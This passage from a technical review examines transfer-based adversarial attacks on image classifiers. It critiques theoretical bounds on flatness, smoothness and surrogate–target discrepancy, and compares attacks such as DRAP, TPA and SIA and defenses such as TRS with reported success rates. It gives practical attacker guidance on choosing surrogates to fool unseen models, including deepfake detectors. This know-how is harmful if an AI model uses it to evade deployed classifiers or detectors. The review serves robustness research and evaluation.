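average of D(x + δ)² ≤ average of [D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖² + (1 + C)‖δ‖²‖g‖² + 2‖δ‖² Σ|hᵢ|].

Here C is at most 1, g is the surrogate's loss gradient at the adversarial example, and hᵢ is the second derivative of its loss with respect to input value i. The terms with D(x) measure how much the two models differ on the original picture. The attacker can influence g and hᵢ by choosing the adversarial example.

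Fan and colleagues use "flatness" only for a small g, and point out that a small g doesn't imply small second derivatives. They illustrate this with sin(x²), whose peaks all have height 1 and slope zero, but whose curvature is about 6.3 at the first peak to the right of zero and 31.4 at the second. Their disagreement with earlier work is therefore partly about what "flatness" means. Chen and colleagues measure flatness by second derivatives, so an example that is flat in their sense would also make the last term of this bound small.

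A flat loss on the surrogate isn't enough to make an attack transfer. Suppose the surrogate's loss is near zero around the original image, then climbs steeply and levels off at 10, while the target's loss stays near zero throughout. An adversarial example on the plateau is flat by any definition, but it fails on the target. The extra terms in an upper bound can't prove this by themselves, because they might only make the bound loose.

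The same example shows how much the bound depends on δ being small. The models agree on the original picture and the surrogate's loss is flat at the end, so every term on the right of the bound is close to zero, even though the losses differ by 10. The bound can therefore hold only for perturbations too small to complete the climb in loss, but a successful attack has to complete that climb.

There is also a problem with the lower limit on the target's loss that Fan and colleagues derive from K, the right-hand side of the bound. They state that the target's squared loss is at least |surrogate's squared loss − K|. When K is larger than the surrogate's squared loss, a looser bound would imply more damage to the target. A valid limit, which follows from the triangle inequality, is that the target's root-mean-square loss is at least the surrogate's minus √K.

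Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, penalizes the average length of the gradient at ten random points around the example, which also discourages strong curvature. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, it fooled a ViT 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP and 43.1% for the ordinary momentum attack. This large gain may not come from lower curvature, because the random points lie up to 16 levels away in each pixel value, as far as the perturbation budget allows, and averaging gradients over such a wide area can improve transfer on its own. The comparison also left out PGN, the most similar earlier attack.

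Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe a further trap, in which an attack settles in an area that looks flat but has a sharp change close by. They distinguish two measures over a neighborhood of radius ξ:

- zeroth-order flatness, the largest amount by which the attack's loss gets worse;
- first-order flatness, ξ times the length of the longest gradient.

RAP uses the zeroth-order measure and PGN the first-order one, and the proposed remedy is a weighted average of the two. Over a distance ξ, the loss can't change by more than ξ times the largest gradient norm along the way. If the neighborhood is a ball, the zeroth-order value is therefore never larger than the first-order value, and any place that is truly flat by the first-order measure is also flat by the combined measure. The problem must come from how attacks estimate these quantities, since a few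 sampled points can miss a narrow spike between them. The new attack outperformed six others, possibly because its sampling is more varied. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) similarly objects that earlier attacks rely too heavily on the sharpest nearby direction.

All these measures describe only the surrogate, which is why the bound by Zheng and colleagues needs its extra term for unlike targets.

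### Smoothness can help either side

An attack computes a gradient at one input and uses it to choose a step to another. On a bumpy surrogate, the gradient mostly reflects the nearest bump, which other models are unlikely to share. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient changes less along the step, so the attack should transfer better. Yet Yang and colleagues, whose bounds link transfer to smoothness and gradient similarity, trained smooth models as a defense.

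The two recommendations are compatible because smoothness limits how much a small perturbation can change the angle between two models' gradients. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the smoothness constant β is 1 and the perturbation has length 0.1. Each gradient can then turn by at most 6 degrees. If the gradients start at right angles, they stay at least 78 degrees apart, and a perturbation built for one model does little to the other. If they start parallel, they stay within 12 degrees of each other, and the perturbation harms both models. With β = 30, each gradient can change by three times its own length, so the starting angle no longer limits the later one. A defender therefore wants smooth models with dissimilar gradients, while an attacker wants a smooth surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's.

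*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang et al.) studied how training affects both properties. Adversarial training makes a model smoother. If the loss is at a minimum on a training picture and its strongest curvature there is σ, the worst perturbation of length r raises the loss by about σr²/2. Training against such perturbations reduces this rise, and so reduces σ.

When Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with larger adversarial perturbations, curvature fell steeply at first and then only slightly, while gradient similarity to ordinary target models kept declining. Transfer therefore rose with weak adversarial training and fell again with strong training. They suggest that similarity declines because adversarial training images lie outside the range of natural images. In support of this, four common ways of altering the training data or labels also reduced gradient similarity and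 generally weakened transfer.

They compared many training methods on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The figures below are their results averaged over four target models, for two perturbation budgets on the 0-to-255 scale.

| How the surrogate was trained | Success rate, budget of 4 | Success rate, budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.3% | 59.1% |
| Strong CutMix (patches of other pictures pasted in) | 5.2% | 16.6% |
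| Adversarial training | 16.6% | 97.1% |
| Penalty on the length of the loss gradient | 22.7% | 96.1% |
| Penalty on how fast the outputs change with the input | 26.5% | 94.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 19.5% | 86.2% |
| SAM and the penalty on output changes | 33.0% | 96.8% |

SAM looks for weights whose neighbors also give a low training loss. This flatness in weight space differs from flatness around an adversarial image, although Chen and colleagues also use the name SAM for the flatness step of their attack. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM was best at aligning a surrogate's gradients with those of other models, while input-side penalties were best at making the surrogate smooth. Combining the two gave the best result at the small budget and nearly the best at the large one.

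SAM is about 3 percentage points ahead of adversarial training at a budget of 4 but 11 points behind at 16. This is consistent with the geometry, since the initial direction matters most over a short step, while over a long step it also matters whether that direction stays useful. The table isn't enough to confirm this explanation, because the training methods also differ in other ways.

### A little robustness in the surrogate

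Slight robustness helps most where ordinary surrogates do worst. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) crafted targeted examples on versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in their adversarial training. The sizes in the table are Euclidean (L2) lengths, measured over the whole image. They are tiny compared with the attack's own perturbations, which could reach a length of about 24.

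| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Trained against length 0.1 | Trained against length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions rather than sort them into ImageNet's classes, so it differs from ResNet-50 in both design and training. For every convolutional target, transfer peaked at a length of about 0.1. Transfer to the transformers and to adversarially trained targets was better with more robust surrogates. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore has to compromise on how robust to make the surrogate.

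Springer and colleagues explain the peak by the features a surrogate uses. A slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A very robust one does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets still use, so attacks built on it do not alter those features. Zhang and colleagues' account of falling gradient similarity may describe the same change, since networks that use different features usually have different gradients.

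*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained models produce perturbations that transfer better than those from ordinary models, so this defense can make a model a better surrogate for attacking others.

Robust surrogates also respond differently to standard techniques such as *input diversity*, which shrinks the picture by a random amount and pads it back to full size before computing each gradient. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, tested this on four ImageNet targets that shared no architecture with the surrogates. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, input diversity raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%, which was still higher than the ordinary surrogate's rate.

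Jiang and Chen offer a candidate explanation for the difference, a balance between bias and noise. Resizing pulls the gradient away from the original picture's gradient by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate. On an ordinary surrogate, whose gradients are noisy, random resizing also averages out some of the noise, and the attack gains more than it loses. A robust surrogate has little noise to remove. A simple measure of gradient noise, fixed in advance, correctly predicted the direction of the effect on seven further ImageNet surrogates. On CIFAR-100, however, the effect almost disappeared and no longer changed direction.

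An evaluator who tests a defense using a robust surrogate with input diversity on will therefore underestimate the attack and overestimate the defense. Jiang and Chen left open how this result applies to ensembles. In a mixed set like the six surrogates of Chen and colleagues, the same transformation could improve the gradients of the four ordinary networks and worsen those of the two robust ones. This would be easy to test by applying the transformation only to the ordinary networks. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust surrogates to work even better than single ones, but didn't test any.

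### Do simpler surrogates overfit less?

*On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Farnia, 2023) connects transfer to how well the surrogate generalizes. Its theorem covers rules for making perturbations, each derived from a surrogate. A rule's score is the damage it does to the most resistant classifier in a given class, and the theorem limits how much this score can drop between training images and new ones. The limit is tighter when the surrogate's weight matrices have small *spectral norms*. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input.

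The theorem therefore concerns new pictures, with the class of target models held fixed. A rule that fails equally on old and new pictures has no gap, so a small gap doesn't imply successful transfer. The gap also may not matter to an attacker who crafts each perturbation directly on the picture being attacked.

The experiments do test transfer to other architectures. Wang and Farnia trained the surrogate and the target on separate halves of the training images, and trained the surrogates adversarially. They reduced overfitting either by capping the spectral norms or by stopping training early. The results below are for attacks made on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and tested on VGG-16, using CIFAR-100. The gap is the difference between the surrogate's accuracy on training and test images.

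| Change to the surrogate | Gap before | Gap after | Transfer before | Transfer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped spectral norms | 79 points | 60 points | 22.9% | 32.3% |
| Early stopping | 76 points | 9 points | 25.2% | 29.4% |

Early stopping and capping the norms both improved transfer, as they did throughout the study. But early stopping nearly removed the gap and added 4 points of transfer, while the cap left most of the gap and added 9. If overfitting were the main obstacle, early stopping should have helped more than the cap. Capping the norms also limits how sharply a network can respond to its input, so smoothness may explain part of the benefit. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that, among their data augmentations, those that gave the best accuracy on new pictures produced the worst surrogates.

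Yao and colleagues recommend simpler surrogates for a different reason. Smaller weights tighten their limit on ensemble complexity. To support the limit, they tested surrogates with constrained weight norms, and they describe a separate ImageNet experiment as showing that controlling complexity improves transfer. They restrict the advice to surrogates that overfit, but an attacker can't use the limit to decide how far to shrink the weights. The limit keeps improving as the weights shrink, although a network with weights held close to zero may learn too little to be a useful surrogate for any target.

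The size of the weights is also a poor measure of simplicity. Dividing all the weights of a three-layer, two-class ReLU network without bias terms by 10 reduces the product of its weight norms by a factor of 1,000. But this doesn't change the label the network assigns to any image or the direction of its loss gradient, so a one-step attack produces exactly the same adversarial example.

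## What if the target is unlike every surrogate model?

An attacker can measure a surrogate's flatness, smoothness and weights without learning anything about the target. Attackers seldom know a deployed classifier's architecture, and the surrogates they can get may differ from it in both design and training. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target, which learned from the same photographs but differ in architecture and training method.

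The bound on transferability error applies only when the target comes from the same population of models as the surrogates, so it doesn't cover a target unlike all of them. If every surrogate is a ResNet, adding a thousand more ResNets would not establish how an adversarial example affects transformers.

### Redefining the population

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by enlarging the population of models, for example to all "low-risk" models, which make few errors. ResNet-50 and ViT both belong to this population, so both count as draws from one distribution. The bound and its proof stay almost unchanged.

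A model can belong to a set without being a random draw from it. An attacker who always collects convolutional networks is sampling only from convolutional networks, so the guarantee covers only those. Suppose instead that half the population is convolutional networks and half is transformers, and that the attacker picks one kind at random and draws all N surrogates from it. Each surrogate alone is a fair draw from the whole population, but the surrogates depend heavily on one another. Adding more of them then can't shrink the sampling term to zero, just as adding exact copies of one model can't. For α = 2 and a loss between 0 and 1, this term stays above 3.5, so the bound is vacuous.

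Enlarging the population also changes what the guarantee covers. An average success rate of 60% could mean 100% on convolutional networks and 20% on transformers, so a guarantee about the average is little use against a transformer. Models with low error rates can also respond differently to the same attack, as Stevinson and colleagues showed with their artificial task.

### Splitting the target's risk

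Zheng and colleagues keep the two populations separate. They define the loss so that lower is better for the attacker. If the loss is 1 when a model resists the attack and 0 when it doesn't, the risk is the share of models that resist. Let R_S(x) be the risk of adversarial example x over the population that the surrogates come from, and R_T(x) its risk over the population of possible targets. Then

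R_T(x) = R_S(x) + [R_T(x) − R_S(x)].

The term in brackets is the *transferability gap*. An attacker can make R_S as small as they like without reducing this gap, so the two terms need separate bounds.

For the gap, they use a family of measures called φ-divergences, which compare two probability distributions. For each possible model, one takes the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the surrogate distribution. A function φ turns the ratio into a penalty that is zero when the ratio is 1, and the divergence is the average penalty under the surrogate distribution. Different penalties give different divergences:

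- total variation distance: ½|ratio − 1|;
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: ratio · ln(ratio);
- χ² divergence: (ratio − 1)².

Applied directly, these measures don't help with a ResNet-50 and a ViT, because they count every difference between the two populations, whether or not it matters to an attack. No network is both convolutional and a transformer, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the other two divergences are infinite.

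Zheng and colleagues therefore define a narrower measure, the *adversarial model discrepancy*, D. It compares only the losses that the two populations give to adversarial examples, and only to examples whose surrogate risk is at most some level r. D is never larger than the full divergence. Their Theorem 2 states that, for any such example,

R_T(x) − R_S(x) ≤ D/c₁ + c₂r.

The condition on the constants c₁ and c₂ depends on the divergence. For the KL version with losses between 0 and 1, c₂ must be at least (e^c₁ − 1 − c₁)/c₁, so a larger c₁ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

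The corollary for total variation is simpler. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the second term disappears, c₁ can be at most 1, and D is the largest absolute difference between R_T and R_S at any eligible example.

### Two populations and three pictures

Suppose the surrogates come from a population of convolutional networks, the targets are transformers, and the perturbation budget allows only three adversarial examples.

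| Adversarial example | Convolutional networks that resist | Transformers that resist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0% | 80% | 80 points |
| Picture 2 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Picture 3 | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

With r = 0.2, pictures 1 and 2 are eligible, and D is 0.8. By the corollary, at most 0 + 0.8 = 80% of transformers resist picture 1, and at most 0.1 + 0.8 = 90% resist picture 2. The true shares are 80% and 50%. Both limits are correct, but an attacker who chose the picture with the lower limit would choose picture 1, which more transformers resist.

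If half the surrogate population is now transformers, the shares of surrogates that resist become 40%, 30% and 35%, and every gap halves. An attacker who minimizes the surrogate risk now picks picture 2, which 50% of transformers resist, compared with 80% for the previous pick. With r = 0.35, pictures 2 and 3 are eligible, D is 0.2, and the limit for picture 2 is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which again equals the actual share. Mixing the populations helped here because the added surrogates were the same kind of model as the target. If the target were a third kind of model, adding transformers would not necessarily shrink the gap.

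With c₁ = 1, the corollary reduces to the claim that the gap at one example is no larger than the largest gap at any eligible example, which is true by definition. The other divergences can't give a much better bound. The proof of Theorem 2 applies the same constants to every eligible example, so the right-hand side is at least the largest gap among them.

It can be far larger. In the first version of the example, picture 1 fools every convolutional network but only 20% of the transformers, so the KL and χ² versions of D are both infinite. With this 0-or-1 loss, they are infinite whenever an eligible example fools all the surrogates but not all the targets, which is the usual outcome of an ensemble attack.

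### Where flatness enters

The other part of the risk, R_S, is an average over a whole population, and the attacker has only K surrogates from it. Zheng and colleagues limit the difference between the population average and the average over those K surrogates with a PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound. In ordinary learning, a PAC-Bayes bound covers a model drawn at random from a distribution, not one fixed model. The statistician chooses one distribution before seeing the data (the prior) and another afterwards (the posterior). The bound limits the average error under the posterior, and it gets looser as the KL divergence between the two distributions grows, because a posterior far from the prior depends more on the particular sample.

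With the roles of models and pictures swapped as before, a natural posterior is a cloud of slightly shifted copies of the adversarial example. A wide cloud pins down less about the example and so costs less, but the attack has to work across all of it, which it does only where the loss is flat. This is the reasoning behind Theorem 3. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_S(x) ≤ max R̂_S(x + u) + √( [ (d/2) · ln(1 + (ε²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln K/d))²) + ln(K/δ) + smaller terms ] / (2(K − 1)) ).

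R̂_S is the average loss over the K surrogates, d is the number of pixel values, ε is the perturbation budget, and the maximum is over all shifts u of length at most ρ. PAC-Bayes alone bounds only the average risk over the cloud. The bound also holds for the example at the cloud's center if random shifts don't make the attack stronger on average, which is likely near a good adversarial example but not everywhere.

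Theorem 4 adds the two limits together:

R_T(x) ≤ R̂_S(x) + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + the square-root term.

*Sharpness* is the amount by which the worst nearby shift raises the surrogates' average loss.

The square-root term is about 37.5 in the paper's ImageNet experiments, where images have 268,203 pixel values, K is 200, and the search for the worst shift covers an eighth of the budget. The share of models that resist can't exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take roughly 280,000 independent surrogates, and the 200 used aren't independent because they are successive versions of five networks.

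### Which terms can an attacker measure?

An attacker can calculate the average loss on the surrogates exactly and get the square-root term from a formula. The attacker can also estimate the sharpness, although a search may miss the worst nearby point. But the attacker can't calculate the discrepancy, because it depends on the losses of models the attacker has never seen. Zheng and colleagues call the target terms "intractable" and use them for intuition about which surrogates to choose.

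Without the discrepancy, the attacker can use the bound to rank choices only by assuming something about the target. Two examples crafted on the same surrogates can have the same discrepancy term, and the bound is then lower for the one with the lower surrogate loss and sharpness. That ranking is right only if the gap is similar for both examples, and it wasn't for pictures 1 and 2. To compare two sets of surrogates, the attacker has to guess which set is closer to the target.

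The KL version at least suggests how to guess. Suppose half of the possible targets, group G, react to some eligible example in one way and the rest react in another. If 25% of the surrogates belong to G, the KL discrepancy is at least 0.14. At 5% it is at least 0.83, and with none it is infinite. The first few surrogates of a missing kind therefore matter most, so an attacker who can't tell which kind the target belongs to should include a few of each.

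Zheng and colleagues conclude from the χ² version that surrogates should vary in how vulnerable they are, but this argument is weaker. If the gap is Δ and the variance of the surrogates' losses is V, the discrepancy at a single example is Δ²/V, which falls as V rises. However, the condition on the constants makes the other term, c₂r, at least c₁V/4. For Δ = 0.4, raising V from 0.04 to 0.16 lowers the discrepancy from 4 to 1, but with the best choice of c₁, the two terms add up to 0.4 in both cases. More variance lowers the limit only if it also reduces the gap.

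### From the bound to an attack

The attack that Zheng and colleagues built on these ideas is called DRAP, and it extends their earlier attack RAP. They sort models into four kinds by crossing two distinctions, convolutional network or transformer and ordinary or adversarial training, because earlier studies had found that these groups have different weaknesses. (Their "transformers" include some close relatives.) They started from five networks:

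- an ordinary ResNet-50;
- ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers;
- an ordinary ViT-B;
- an adversarially trained ResNet-50;
- an adversarially trained XCiT-S, which is a transformer.

They trained each of the five for 40 more epochs (passes through the training data), mostly at unusually high learning rates, and saved a copy after every epoch. This gave them 200 surrogates.

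DRAP processes the surrogates one at a time. For each, it takes five small steps that weaken the adversarial example on that surrogate, then computes the gradient at the weakened version and uses it, with momentum, to update the original example. RAP searches for one weakening shift for all the surrogates together. A shift that weakens the attack on average across several different models may not weaken it much on any of them, so DRAP finds a separate shift for each.

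Zheng and colleagues compared DRAP with 23 earlier attacks on 1,000 pictures. The table shows untargeted success rates on 31 unseen ImageNet models, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. "Hardened" models were adversarially trained. SIA applies different random transformations to different regions of a picture.

| Attack | Ordinary convolutional | Ordinary transformers | Hardened convolutional | Hardened transformers | All 31 |
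|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 45.2% | 19.5% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 25.4% |
| Common-weakness attack | 59.6% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| SIA | 82.9% | 49.2% | 17.5% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| DRAP | 80.3% | 42.6% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

DRAP had the best overall average, but by only 1.1 percentage points, and SIA did better on both groups of ordinary models. DRAP had a much larger lead in the targeted test, with a budget of 16, where it scored 43.5% against SIA's 29.4%. In that test SIA almost never succeeded against hardened models, while DRAP reached 13.4% on the convolutional ones and 11.4% on the transformers. AdaEA, which weights surrogates by how well their steps transfer, did about equally well on these two groups. Combining DRAP with SIA raised the untargeted average to 51.1%, so the two methods don't just duplicate each other.

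The comparison gives DRAP one advantage, because the earlier attacks used only the five original networks. The ablations help to separate the effect of the extra surrogates from that of the search for flatness. A version of RAP's search run on the enlarged set averaged 43.9%, compared with 25.4% for RAP on five networks. A similar version of the common-weakness attack averaged 44.9%, up from 34.5%. DRAP's own search added only another point or two, and on ordinary transformers the enlarged-set version of RAP did better than DRAP (47.0% against 42.6%).

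Removing the flatness search from DRAP lowered the average from 46.1% to 43.6%. The loss was largest on ordinary transformers, at 6.3 points, and under 1 point on each hardened group. When DRAP was combined with three other techniques, the flatness search added between 1.1 and 2.2 points. It helped every time, which is consistent with the bound, but the surrogates mattered far more.

It's less clear that the extra surrogates helped by reducing the mismatch with the target. Most are copies of a network already in the set, so they add no new kind of model. They may instead keep the attack from overfitting to five particular sets of weights, which would lower the surrogate part of the risk without changing the gap.

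### Removing one kind of surrogate

In the main comparison, every target belonged to one of the four kinds that the surrogates covered. A stricter test removed all surrogates of one kind and attacked targets of that kind.

| Kind of model removed from the surrogates | Success on that kind before | Success on that kind after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformers | 42.6% | 35.2% |
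| Hardened convolutional | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Hardened transformers | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Success fell in every case, but by very different amounts. Excluding the ordinary convolutional networks removed both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, so all the remaining ordinary surrogates came from ViT-B. Excluding the ordinary transformers removed only ViT-B and left ConvNeXt-T, which seems to substitute for both kinds. In a separate test, using ConvNeXt-T as the only ordinary starting network worked about as well as using separate convolutional networks and transformers. The drops for hardened models are small partly because success against them was already low.

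Removing only half the surrogates of one kind made little difference, and keeping a quarter still worked much better than keeping none. This fits the KL calculation, in which the first few surrogates added from a missing kind matter most. DRAP also beat the five earlier attacks tested with the same surrogates removed.

Zheng and colleagues found that training mattered more than architecture. Removing ordinary surrogates had little effect on attacks against hardened models, and vice versa. But removing convolutional networks usually weakened attacks on transformers with the same type of training, and removing transformers usually weakened attacks on such convolutional networks. They therefore advise attackers with few surrogates to mix ordinary and hardened models before mixing architectures.

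### What surrogate and target share

A set of 31 existing models can't cleanly show which similarities matter, because models that differ in architecture usually differ in training too. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated the two in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* by training 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that label a picture of a face as real or manipulated. They trained one detector for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated pictures. They then measured transfer between all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

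They used two attacks: AutoAttack, a standard suite for testing robustness, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and added noise. Both attacks fooled the surrogate, the detector the researchers had full access to, more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The table shows how much higher the success rate was when surrogate and target shared a property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

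| Shared by surrogate and target | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

All eight gains are statistically significant. Under AutoAttack, sharing an exact architecture mattered most, and sharing only the broad family mattered much less. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data mattered more than architecture. The pretraining result suggests that training on deepfakes doesn't erase weaknesses a network picked up earlier, so two detectors that look unrelated may still share them. Mamede and colleagues found no significant difference between transfer from transformers to convolutional networks and transfer the other way. They trained each detector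 only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Many pictures can be vulnerable even when average transfer is low. For each target, the team excluded every surrogate that had the same architecture or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated pictures. They counted a picture as vulnerable if an adversarial example made on any remaining surrogate, with either attack, fooled the target. On average across targets, 64.5% of the pictures were vulnerable. This is an upper limit for that set of surrogates, since an attacker without access to the target wouldn't know which example to submit. The remaining surrogates could still resemble the target by sharing its pretraining.

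These results are hard to fit into any theory that gives each pair of populations a single distance. The detectors were the same under both attacks, but the similarities that mattered most changed with the attack. The full divergence between two populations doesn't depend on the attack. The discrepancy in Zheng and colleagues' bound doesn't either once r is fixed, because it takes the worst case over all eligible examples, including those that a given attack would never find.

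## Has the theory led to better attacks or better defenses?

Researchers can use a theory to explain a method that already works, to suggest an untried change, or to predict the size of an effect before testing it. Explaining is the easiest, because the result is already known and the theory only has to get the direction right. Suggesting a change is riskier, although the change can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory. A correct prediction of an effect's size is the least likely of the three to be due to luck.

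| Method | How theory came in |
|---|---|
| Attacking several surrogates together | Explained the benefit, eight years after the first ensemble attack |
| Searching for flat peaks (RAP and PGN) | Explained how the attacks are related, after an analogy with training had inspired them |
| Common-weakness attack | Suggested looking for points that are flat and close to every surrogate's minimum |
| DRAP | Suggested more varied surrogates and a separate search for flatness on each |
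| Surrogates with smaller weights | Suggested the change, through a limit on ensemble complexity |
| Training a group of models to resist transfer (TRS) | Suggested combining smoothness with dissimilar gradients |

None of these cases includes a prediction of how large the effect would be. The logarithmic rule for adding surrogates does give sizes, but Liu and colleagues fitted it to their results instead of deriving it. Jiang and Chen came closer when they fixed a measure of gradient noise in advance and correctly predicted whether random resizing would help or hurt on seven further surrogates, though they didn't predict by how much.

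### Surrogates with smaller weights

Yao and colleagues tested their advice about simpler surrogates on ImageNet, using VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer (a vision transformer) as surrogates. They fine-tuned each one with a sparse softmax loss, which encourages a network to spread its probability over fewer labels, and then ran three attacks on the original and fine-tuned versions. The table shows the results of two of the attacks on the five targets that weren't also surrogates.

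| Unseen target | Momentum, original | Momentum, fine-tuned | SIA, original | SIA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.0% | 68.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.3% | 39.0% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| PiT-B | 53.8% | 54.5% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Swin-T | 66.7% | 68.1% | 96.1% | 97.5% |

With SVRE, the third attack, success on these targets rose by 1.6 to 2.2 points. Across all three attacks, the average gain on unseen targets was 1.7 points. Yao and colleagues also tested the three surrogate architectures as targets, for a total of 24 comparisons. Success fell in only three of the 24, by at most 0.2 points. The largest gain, 9.5 points, was on Visformer, which is one of the surrogate architectures, so it is weak evidence of transfer.

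The improvement is small but fairly consistent, though it's much less clear that smaller weights caused it. The overall weight norm fell by 21% for Visformer and 11% for VGG-16, but by only 1% for Inception-v3. The new loss also changed the networks' outputs, and therefore the gradients the attacks follow. Even extra training with the ordinary loss might have helped. Yao and colleagues report no such control, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

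The size of the gain isn't clearly related to the formula either. For fully connected networks, the complexity limit contains the product of the layers' weight norms. If all 16 layers of VGG-16 shrank by 11%, that product would fall by about 85%. VGG-16 isn't fully connected, so this is only a rough guide, but a gain of one or two points can't be derived from an 85% fall in the limit.

In another test, Yao and colleagues varied the weights more directly by capping the norm of every weight vector at one of six levels. They used three fully connected and three convolutional designs and measured classification accuracy under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Average accuracy was 80.5% with the loosest cap (5.0), 77.9% with a cap of 1.0, and 92.1% with the tightest (0.1). Tightening the cap therefore strengthened the attack a little at first and then weakened it a lot. The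 theoretical limit does not predict this turning point.

### Theory-led attacks under common conditions

Researchers usually test a new attack in settings they chose themselves, but Wang and colleagues ran every attack in their collection on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with the same perturbation budget and ten steps for every untargeted attack. They tested the attacks against four convolutional networks, four transformers, and five defenses. One defense was adversarially trained, one used random noise to stabilize its predictions, and three were designed to remove the perturbation before classifying the image.

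The ensemble attacks used the four convolutional targets as surrogates, so success on those targets doesn't measure transfer. The benchmark's averages still include it. The next table leaves those targets out and also includes attacks that used only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogates | Average on four transformers | Average on five defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 31.5% |
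| RAP | ResNet-50 | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| Maximin expected flatness | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| Distribution-relevant attack | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Operator-perturbation attack | ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Plain averaging | Four convolutional networks | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Common-weakness attack | Four convolutional networks | 39.7% | 46.0% |

The common-weakness attack has one of the most explicit theoretical motivations of any ensemble method, but it did worse than plain averaging on both groups. It fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, so ten steps may have been too few. The original experiments also used six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained. The comparison doesn't refute the inequality behind the attack, which doesn't specify how many steps are needed, but an attacker who relied on that inequality would have chosen the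 weaker attack here.

Flatness has a better record. Maximin expected flatness, which uses the neighborhood sampling developed by Qiu and colleagues, was the best of the attacks that change only how the gradient is calculated. But researchers adopted flatness by analogy with model training and proved results about it later. RAP also searches for flat regions and did far worse, so an attack's success depends heavily on how it searches for them.

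The best attack on transformers applies random transformations and perturbations to the picture and combines the resulting gradients, much like data augmentation in training. With a single surrogate, it did far better than any ensemble method in the benchmark. The distribution-relevant attack is based on the idea that a picture less typical of its class should mislead other classifiers too, so it fine-tunes the surrogate to make its gradients show how a picture becomes less typical. This idea is closer to the explanations based on patterns in the data than to any of the bounds.

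These comparisons don't equalize computation. The benchmark fixes the number of steps, but some attacks calculate many gradients at each step, while plain momentum calculates one. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than variance tuning, an older method that averages gradients from around the current image. They attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. An attack's reported success is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind it, unless the researchers compared it with the best existing methods.

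### Training models not to share weaknesses

The clearest case of theory suggesting a defense is the training method in *TRS*. The defender runs several models as one classifier and wants an attack on one member to fail on the others. For each pair of models F and G, with loss gradients g_F and g_G, the method adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max (‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖).

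The first term measures how similar the two gradients are at a training picture. It uses the absolute value because otherwise training would push the gradients toward opposite directions, making the models contradict each other instead of being unrelated. The second term penalizes the length of the two gradients at the nearby point where they are longest. The constants λₐ and λ_b weight the two terms.

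This penalty only partly matches the theorem behind it. The upper bound on transfer uses the highest similarity at any input, but the penalty reduces similarity at the training images. The bound also uses β, which is hard to control directly, so Yang and colleagues penalize gradient length as a substitute. Gradient length also appears separately in the bound, as the constant B.

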